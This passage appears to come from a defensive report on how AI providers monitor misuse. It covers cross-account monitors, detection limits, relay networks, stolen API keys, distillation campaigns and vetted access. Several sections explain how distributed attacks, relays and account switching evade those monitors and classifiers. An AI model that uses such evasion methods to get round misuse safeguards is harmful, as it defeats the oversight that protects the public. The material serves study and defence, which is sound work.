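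*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which applied the idea to other actions, such as logging in and uploading photos. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same network address or the same target and happen at nearly the same time, for instance within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts upload 10 and 12 photos from one address in a week and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 57%. SynchroTrap links pairs above a chosen similarity and treats each connected group as a suspected campaign.

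A shared IP address is much stronger evidence that accounts are acting together if the accounts are also repeatedly active at the same times. On one day, most of the IP addresses used to log in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Strangers on the same mobile network often share an address, but they rarely keep acting within the same hour.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's specialists reviewed random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. In each of the three applications that already had other defenses, those defenses had missed at least 70% of the accounts. Some of the accounts ranked well in SybilRank, the trust-graph method described earlier, probably because attackers had hijacked them from people with real friends.

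That accuracy came partly from ignoring small groups. Facebook's security team set a minimum group size of 200 accounts, and almost every account in the groups above that size turned out to be malicious. The 1,111-account farm in the bulk extraction example would exceed this minimum, but a group of twelve accounts sharing a task would be ignored.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts an attacker can run from one address by spreading out the accounts' actions. For a week divided into hours, the limit is a number with 50 digits, so it offers no practical protection. Their better reason to expect synchronised behaviour is that attackers have few machines and must meet customers' deadlines. A company copying a competitor's model is under similar pressure.

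One of SynchroTrap's best clues is that fake Likes have to go to the customer's page. An AI provider lacks this clue because all its users send requests to the same few models. If a farm's accounts share neither an address nor a device, they have only the subject of their requests in common, so the provider has to compare what people write.

### A memory for each user

Some defenses already look beyond a single conversation. In their 2025 experiments on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues stored up to 30 past requests for each user. They kept the requests that looked most suspicious individually, rather than the most recent, so that a long run of harmless questions would not push out the suspicious ones. A classifier then read the whole list and judged the user.

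With the open model Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the detection score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers set the defense to catch 90% of attacks that split up a task, only 13–19% of its flags were correct.

Keeping a memory for each account works only if the attacker keeps using one account. If twelve questions come from twelve accounts, each memory contains only one question, and the memories give the classifier no more information than the individual questions would.

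Brown and colleagues suggest that providers make disposable accounts harder to get. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators gave Claude many small, plausible tasks. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. Anthropic's report doesn't describe how the operators divided the work among accounts, so the case is only weak evidence that a provider can follow an attacker from one account to another.

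### A memory for all users

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, extended the monitor's memory across accounts. They first built a test attack in which an open model directed several GPT-5.2 agents, each of which was given only one ordinary-looking piece of the work. The open model couldn't solve any of a set of hard hacking exercises by itself, but together with the agents it solved 37–40% of them. An ordinary monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

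When a request arrives, the new monitor starts with the same judgment, in which a small language model scores how suspicious the conversation looks from 0 to 1. Another program then turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things.

Next, the monitor puts the conversation into a cluster with similar ones, whichever accounts they came from. It compares the conversation only with the centre of each cluster, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long. If a provider had a million recent conversations in 5,000 clusters, this would take 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. A conversation that isn't close to any centre starts a new cluster. The monitor keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster and drops duplicates.

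The monitor escalates a request if the request's own score is high or if other accounts in its cluster have raised enough suspicion. For example, the rule might require a cluster's three highest scores to be at least 0.4 each and at least 1.5 in total. Conversations from three accounts that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 would raise little concern separately, but their total of 1.65 meets the threshold. A language model then reads the new request alongside the related ones and decides whether to refuse it. Few requests are escalated, so about 99% are barely delayed.

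To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 of their attacks among logs of honest work by coding and web-browsing agents. For comparison, they had the same small model judge each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and an honest conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations interrupted | Interrupted per million |
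|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100, stricter setting | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100, stricter setting | Cross-account | 85% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

The cross-account monitor outperformed the ordinary one in every comparison. With 100 honest conversations for each harmful one and a false-positive rate of 1.47% for both monitors, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor had to interrupt about twice as many honest conversations as the cross-account monitor did. The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

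Early warning matters because a provider can't recall data that an attacker has already stolen. But all 17 monitor configurations tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) did poorly at identifying when a task split into parts became harmful, even when the whole task was in one transcript.

Six testers who could see how the cross-account monitor worked then spent two months trying to evade it, using more than 1,100 user identities. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because testers tried similar ones from one account after another. This could make new accounts much less useful to an attacker. In the earlier cost example, a search for a jailbreak took 100 accounts, each starting with a clean record. If the clusters retain the failed attempts, a new account comes under suspicion as soon as its owner tries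 something similar.

### A million conversations

With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 conversations a day on a service with a million honest ones. If ten attackers are also active that day, each dividing a task among twelve conversations, and the monitor performs as it did in the test, it would catch six or seven of the attackers. That is roughly 2,200 honest conversations interrupted for each attack caught.

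The share of interruptions that are justified is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor interrupts, and f is the false-positive rate. In the test, about 1% of conversations were harmful. Even if the monitor had interrupted all of those, at most 40% of its interruptions would have been justified. On the service with ten attackers, only 120 conversations in a million are harmful, and the same calculation gives less than 1%. The monitor is no worse in the second case, but attacks are much rarer. For half of the interruptions to be justified, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.012%, less than a hundredth of its level in the test.

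People could not review all these cases. At five minutes each, 14,700 cases would take 1,225 hours, a day's work for about 150 reviewers.

The mistakes would fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security testers. If they fell at random instead, someone with 20 conversations a week would have about a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once in a week. The honest traffic in the test came largely from ordinary programming, so a service with many security professionals might have a higher rate of mistakes.

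Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on what the provider does when it flags a conversation. If it refuses a request, the user can often rephrase it, and most users would put up with that occasionally. Banning the accounts behind 14,700 honest conversations a day would be far worse, so a provider could use a signal this weak to trigger closer checks but not bans.

### Honest groups that look suspicious

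The cross-account monitor works only if some requests look slightly suspicious. In distillation, every request may be a harmless maths question, so a provider can detect the campaign only from the pattern across accounts. Khilar studied what a provider can learn from that pattern when cards, addresses and devices provide no evidence.

The main obstacle to detecting coordinated attackers is that groups of ordinary users also behave alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A program that searches for each week's most coordinated group will always find one, even if nobody is attacking.

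The provider therefore needs a threshold that honest groups rarely exceed, which Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. To limit false alarms to, say, 1% of weeks, it can score the most distinctive honest group in each past week and set the threshold above 99% of those scores. If the threshold is 3, the provider detects a campaign that scores 3.2 and misses one that scores 2.8. The second campaign may look quite unlike a typical group of users, but some honest groups score even higher.

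The barrier depends entirely on how honest users behave, so it can change. Khilar measured how closely honest accounts moved together and divided this by the same measure after shuffling requests among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in one period of a public chat log and 2.22 in a later one. A provider would have to keep measuring its own traffic, because a threshold that works in July might fail in September when students return.

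Khilar also proves that some campaigns are impossible to detect reliably from requests alone. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, an honest group sends requests with exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. The detector can't distinguish these weeks from weeks with the campaign, so it must raise the alarm at the same rate in both. If it may raise false alarms in at most a share α of ordinary weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most α/π of the weeks when the campaign is active. For example, if α is 1% and π is 20%, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of those weeks.

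This limit depends on strong assumptions. The honest group must have as many accounts as the campaign, and its requests must be statistically identical to the campaign's and independent of everyone else's traffic that week. Someone collecting training data probably won't send requests that match honest users', because they want more useful questions than ordinary users ask. A service that forwards real customers' requests might come much closer. The proof also covers only what users write, so a shared payment card could still expose the campaign.

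If a campaign differs slightly from honest traffic, evidence builds up over time. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average to detect the campaign, where α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how much the detector's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a D of 1 gives 4.6 weeks and a D of 0.1 gives 46 weeks. To catch the 90-day bulk extraction job before it finishes, the provider would need a D of at least 0.36. A campaign that looks more like honest traffic takes longer to detect, so a short job may finish before the provider catches it.

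### A test on 17 later weeks

Khilar also tested detectors on simulated campaigns in the same chat log. Each campaign used 50 accounts, and each account sent about 33 requests a week, no more than a typical active user. The detectors summarise the topics of each account's requests, compare each summary with the previous month's traffic, and look for accounts that differ from that traffic in the same direction.

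A detector adjusted repeatedly on the same data may work only on that data. Khilar therefore fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in development. Three detectors caught simple campaigns, which used questions from a maths dataset, in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of checks. On the development weeks, detectors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none.

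The 2% false alarm rate is for checks of a whole group of accounts over a week, so it is not comparable with the 1.47% of conversations falsely flagged in the other experiment. A provider that made one check a week would have about one false alarm a year. But most of these checks covered 252 accounts or fewer. A provider that divided a million active accounts into groups of 250 would make 4,000 checks a week and get about 80 false alarms each week. It would probably also miss the campaign, because the campaign's 50 accounts would be spread across nearly 50 groups. When Khilar put only one campaign account in each group, every detector failed.

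A large provider would have to examine all its accounts together, and the campaign would be a tiny share of them. In the successful tests, the campaign made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. The 1,111-account farm would fall below that share on any service with more than about 44,000 active accounts.

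When Khilar told the detector which accounts to score, the campaign still stood out among 10,000 accounts. Without that help, the detector failed because it picked out groups of honest accounts instead.

Even on a small service, an alarm doesn't show that anyone is copying the model. Companies and researchers often compare AI models on standard sets of questions. In the development weeks, honest groups that ran a well-known maths test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. A broader test covering many subjects set it off in 2–7% of weeks. The detectors flag groups that concentrate on a topic other users rarely ask about, whatever the reason.

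Both Brown and colleagues and Khilar found that campaigns adapted to a monitor lower its detection rate, in some cases to almost nothing.

A provider can also test a suspected group by slowing it down at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this exposed every campaign that reassigned its work. But honest teams with backup accounts set off the test 82–98% of the time because they reassign work too. The test takes about three months and gives innocent customers worse service in the meantime.

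### Starting from a few known accounts

Metadata can show where to look for a campaign. In Khilar's best-case test, described earlier, a detector that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts (15 accounts) found nearly all the rest. The test used populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, of which the campaign made up between 0.5% and 2%. At such shares, detectors that started with no known accounts had failed. With 15 known accounts, the detector only has to find the accounts that most resemble them, rather than identify which of many unusual groups is the campaign.

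The detector also flags honest users. The campaign had only 50 accounts, 15 of which were already known, and the detector added the 50 accounts most similar to those 15. If the added accounts included none of the known ones, at least 15 of them belonged to honest users. A provider that closed all 65 accounts would wrongly ban at least three for every ten it banned correctly.

Investigators can also start with requests and then turn to metadata. In the development weeks, when one detector raised an alarm from requests alone, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 16 in a campaign of 50. Investigators could look up the cards and devices behind those accounts, use that metadata to find more accounts, and then search again for accounts with similar requests.

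This works best against large farms. If an attacker divides a task among twelve accounts, only about four of them are in the 30%, and each may have sent a single request, so a search for similar accounts has very little data to compare. Shared metadata, or a monitor that can recognise the pieces of one harmful task, would probably be more useful.

### The cost to everyone else

The provider has to compare all its users' conversations to find a few attackers. Providers already run classifiers on individual requests, but cross-account monitoring uses one person's words as evidence about another. The system keeps suspicious passages in a cluster's memory, and a model or human reviewer may later read them alongside passages from other users. For most conversations, the provider could keep only embeddings, which reveal less than the text, but it needs the text when it escalates a case.

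Khilar warns that pooling everyone's requests can also create side channels, which let outsiders infer private information from how a system behaves. For example, a user who gets a refusal for an apparently harmless request might guess that others had recently asked about the same thing.

Groups that share an unusual interest are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Members of a support group for a rare disease, or journalists working on the same leak, might ask similar questions in the same week. A user flagged for sharing a payment card with a banned account can explain whose card it is, but a user flagged for writing about the same things as a group of strangers will find it much harder to show that they don't know them.

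Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement. Reviewers could handle 80 alarms a week, though each alarm would involve a whole group of accounts and take much longer to examine than a single conversation.

A mild response also reduces the harm of a mistake. Facebook sent CAPTCHAs or text-message codes to many of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected. An innocent user could pass the challenge in a minute, but some attackers could too. In each application, SynchroTrap caught 5–15% of the accounts a second time, partly because someone had passed the earlier challenge. An AI provider could instead ask a suspected group for identity documents, which would cost a farm more but would burden every innocent member of the group.

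To follow an attacker who splits the work among providers, those providers would have to pool their users' conversations. Companies would then examine questions from people who had never used their services.

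## Stolen, lent and resold access to AI models

Caps, bans and sign-up checks all rely on an account being used by its registered holder. In 2026 AI companies reported many cases in which the registered holder did not exist, had lost the account to a thief, or was passing on strangers' requests. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

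Anthropic said the companies got around its regional block through relays, which send many customers' requests through the relays' own accounts. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so they can keep operating after losing accounts on one of them.

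In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic counted about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

The campaign seems to have grown after that. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts. Most of the requests came through two pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, so one account could serve several competing firms.

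Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved some of the exchanges to train its models. One customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person without knowing that it would reach an American company. Anthropic says DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude.

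Two other companies apparently collected Claude's answers to other people's questions. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of users' conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the relay customers' exchanges, partly because the relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own.

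### How hard each account worked

The table shows how many exchanges each account handled per day and what would have happened under the cap of 100 a day used in earlier examples. The company names are Anthropic's attributions.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day | Effect of a cap of 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure | 24,000 | 16 million | Not given | Unknown (667 in total) | Unclear |
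| Alibaba, June letter | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 | None on the average account |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 857 | 30,000 accounts needed |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 282 | 771 accounts needed |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 | None on the average account |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 | None on the average account |

A cap of 100 requests per account per day would have forced Alibaba to run more than eight times as many accounts on its busiest day. It would have made no difference to Moonshot, whose accounts averaged fewer requests than many ordinary users send in a morning. Slowing Moonshot down would have required a cap of about five requests a day, which would have made Anthropic's service nearly useless.

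These averages assume that every account stayed open throughout, so they probably understate daily use while an account was open. If Anthropic closed each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter after five days, for example, each would have sent about 230 requests a day instead of 26. Use per account also varied by company. In the February disclosure, Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account, about five times the overall average.

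By contrast, the figure of 43,000 exchanges per account given earlier for the largest campaign is probably too high. It comes from dividing 151 million exchanges by the 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. The first pool alone had more accounts than that, so the true average was probably 30,000 or less.

Real API limits are much looser than 100 requests a day. At the 500 requests a minute that OpenAI allows on its lowest paid tier, an account could send 857 requests in under two minutes. Anthropic's monthly spending caps might matter more. At 857 requests a day, an account would send about 26,000 a month. These would cost about $260 at one cent each, well within the $500 cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. At ten cents each, which is plausible for long programming tasks, they would cost $2,600 and exceed the caps on the two lowest tiers.

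Some other kinds of misuse take as many exchanges as distillation. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people on dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 real people took part in the conversations. The studio got its access mainly from relays. If each account were capped at 100 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 1,700 accounts at any one time.

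### Accusations and replies

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its claims. It says it identified the companies in the February disclosure from network addresses, data attached to the requests and the machines involved. In some cases other AI companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

Others have made similar accusations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that OpenAI had described distillation by named Chinese companies and that Google had described similar activity without naming anyone. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes an April memo in which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

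On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint advisory. In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the targets included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies, so the advisory does not necessarily confirm Anthropic's claims independently.

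The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this stops short of accusing the government of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

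Alibaba had also not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June letter, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic's accusations were meant to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain why anyone would need 25,000 accounts under false names.

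Even if Anthropic has misidentified some of the companies, somebody ran thousands of accounts whose registered holders were not the people using them, and that matters more for account controls than which company was responsible.

### The market for resold access

Many relay customers have no interest in distillation. They may live in a country the provider excludes, lack an accepted payment card, or want a lower price.

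*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a supply chain of specialists, including account farms, sellers of phone verifications, brokers of false identities and resellers of unused quotas. Relays can charge less than the official price and still make a profit because some pool free credits, split subscriptions among several customers or misuse student and company discounts, while others use accounts opened with stolen cards.

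Several studies indicate the market's size, but none measures all of it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code that accompanied papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 relied on at least one unofficial service that sold access in restricted regions. The researchers eventually found 17 such services in the code for 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

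Most of these customers were academics, many at institutions in China. A provider that bans a relay's accounts therefore cuts off many people doing ordinary research along with anyone doing harm, though the academics were getting around the provider's regional rules.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of 64 AI services into APIs for other programs. Of these projects, 93% date from 2026. About a fifth of the routes they use to reach a model can switch among several accounts, which combines their free allowances. The study didn't count users, but the most popular project had more than 75,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

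For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Ten advertised prices more than 5% below the official ones, nine charged about the same and one charged more. The researchers deliberately recruited both discounted and undiscounted relays, so this doesn't show how common discounts are. They don't claim that the relays broke any provider's rules.

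Relays that advertise low prices may still bill customers more than the provider would. Five of the relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. If a relay charges half the official price per token and adds 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token request, the customer pays for 5,200 tokens at half price, or 2.6 times what the input would have cost from the provider.

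Customers may also get a weaker model than the one they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of service and model, and 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. The test covered only three services, and a failure doesn't prove that the seller substituted another model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, also reports a notable increase in scams involving fake resale of Claude access.

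Counts of relays overstate how many people have got around a provider's controls, because a customer who pays for a frontier model but receives answers from a small one has not gained any dangerous capability.

### Stolen keys

Relays also buy stolen API keys. Anthropic says that thieves most often find keys that customers accidentally left in public code, apps or websites. Others take them during a break-in. According to Anthropic, a relay often uses a stolen key until its allowance runs out and then replaces it.

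One group used a fake relay to steal login details. Its customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude, but the relay sent their requests to a different model, and software it supplied stole the login details of their real Anthropic accounts. The group then sold these details to other relays, so accounts in the customers' own names could end up on the market.

A stolen key saves the thief money and hides who is responsible, because the provider's records point to the victim. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist relied entirely on stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

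Another criminal group broke into a company that tested AI models and stole its keys for several AI providers. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying but failing to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that in this case, as in the others, the keys came from customers' systems and not from its own.

A stolen business key can also have far more capacity than a personal account. Under OpenAI's limits, the bulk extraction job of ten million exchanges would take about 14 days on one key from the lowest paid tier and about 11 hours on one from the highest. The victim would probably notice before the job finished, because it would add $100,000 to their bill at one cent per exchange. A $500 monthly spending cap would stop the thief after 50,000 exchanges. Spending caps therefore help against theft even where they do little to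 stop an account farm.

A provider can ban a fake account, but banning a customer whose key was stolen would punish the victim and might shut down a product that thousands of people use. The provider instead has to cancel the key and help the customer secure their systems, which leaves the thief free to look for another key.

### Biological research through relays

In its September report, Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm. The same research might help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

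The first investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States, and its developers had also obtained access through resellers and accounts under false identities.

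Anthropic banned the accounts it found and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further with ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. At that point, the scientists were still reaching Claude through other companies. The platform also began to send other companies' models the biology questions that Claude was likely to refuse. The classifier had blocked all the original requests about the grant, but Claude later gave some editorial help with the research.

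In the second case, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a potentially dangerous influenza virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its more capable models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers thus limited what the researcher gained, although the regional block had failed.

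In the third case, a relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5, a more capable model, to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

A cap of 100 requests a day would have restricted this relay, which must have sent thousands. But the customer with the grant application needed only an hour, and could have finished the work through a relay that spread its customers over more accounts. The actual relay was easier to identify by its network connections than by its request volume, because it shared some of those connections with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned.

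The last two cases concerned toxins, and the classifiers mostly let the work through, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds. It banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules.

Anthropic then reviewed 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the most advanced biological capabilities should be open only to users it has reason to trust.

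### Why one account per person is not enough

If a provider could guarantee that each person had at most one account, many of the operations above would have been harder. Alibaba's first pool would have required nearly 5,000 real people, and the operator of the biology platform could not have returned under a new name without someone else's help.

Hiring people to pass identity checks would add little to the cost of such a campaign, though. Some people have charged $8 per check, and at that rate 5,000 of them would cost $40,000. That is less than 3% of the roughly $1.5 million that the answers in the Alibaba campaign would have cost at one cent per exchange. The main difficulty would be finding and managing so many people.

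Limiting each person or company to one account at sign-up, even perfectly, doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen API key. The victim is a real customer with one legitimate account, and the thief doesn't have to sign up. Checking the account holder's identity again might not help, since the victim would pass.

A relay separates the person who passed the check from the person who asks the questions. If 1,000 people each lend their only account to a relay, the provider sees 1,000 different people, but the relay may have 12,000 customers. The provider may have banned some of them. If one customer asks for something dangerous, the provider can ban the lender, but the relay will send that customer's next request through another lender's account.

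A relay that saves its customers' conversations can support distillation without sending any requests of its own. With 10,000 customers who each ask ten questions a day, it would collect ten million exchanges in 100 days. Every question would come from a real person with their own reason for asking, so the relay would be hard to detect from what its users write. The cap would have no effect, because none of the customers would come near it.

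Some channels also prevent the provider from reviewing past requests. Under a zero-data-retention arrangement, the provider doesn't keep a customer's requests and answers after replying. Law firms and hospitals may have good reasons to want this, but the biology platform used such a channel to hide its users' work. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the provider can't look for patterns in earlier requests. An intermediary with one genuine company account could therefore hide a task split into harmless-looking parts.

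Each of these methods has a weak point. The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill, lenders have to trust the relay with their accounts, and a company that resells a private channel risks losing its contract. But the provider has to detect the misuse while the accounts are in use, because a sign-up check happens too early to reveal it.

### What the agencies recommended

*NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) summarises three measures that the agencies recommended in their joint advisory. The first is to look for unusual accounts, including personal subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest and accounts that send requests at the rate of a large company. This could catch a pool like Alibaba's at its peak. It would probably miss Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, with six requests a day each, unless the provider recognised that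 they belonged together.

The agencies also warned that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. Every account might belong to a real employee. The provider would have to distinguish a company that uses its subscriptions to write software from one that collects the answers for training, and each employee's use might look much the same in either case.

The second recommendation is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. This reduces the value of the campaign instead of raising its cost. In the earlier example, the ten million answers were worth $1 million, and the attacker could afford about $147 per account. If the changes halved the value of the answers, the attacker could afford only about $65 per account.

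The drawback is that the provider would have to make the changes secretly, because an attacker who noticed them would switch accounts. The Next Web objects that customers under false suspicion would get worse answers and never find out. This is a serious objection, because even in Khilar's best-case test the detector flagged many honest accounts along with the campaign's. Unlike a banned customer, someone who unknowingly relies on a worse answer about their medication or their company's bookkeeping can't appeal. The agencies suggested that providers tell legitimate researchers about the changes, but a provider that could reliably recognise legitimate users would have much less need for secrecy.

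When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require an identity check and ban the account if the user fails. Honest customers can keep their account by passing the check, but a relay operator could pay the registered holder to pass it. Anthropic also says it tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, instead of banning them one at a time.

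The third recommendation is for AI companies, cloud platforms and legitimate services that openly combine many providers' models to share information about suspicious activity. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies also want governments to take part. Sharing would help against operators who spread their requests over several services. The Next Web reports that some operators switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

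Sharing account lists would help less when providers protect their models to different degrees. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Even if Anthropic had given that company a complete list of Zhipu's accounts, Zhipu could have continued with new ones until the company strengthened its model's safeguards.

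## Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Account controls are least effective against people who need very little from a model, because one or two ordinary accounts are enough. A provider can instead use vetted access, in which the model refuses dangerous requests by default and the provider lifts the refusal only for users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked. If attackers can't bypass the refusals, opening more anonymous accounts doesn't give them access to the dangerous capabilities.

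Shah and colleagues propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, so that attackers have fewer ways to reach those capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic now run such programs in cybersecurity and biology, where the same skill can protect people or harm them.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, which will look for weaknesses in software but won't write programs that exploit them. Anthropic sends riskier security requests and life sciences research questions to its less capable Opus models. Only vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards for their field.

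*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows what each level of access changes. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability. Under the safeguards for verified defenders, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users it had checked more closely, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on a local test system.

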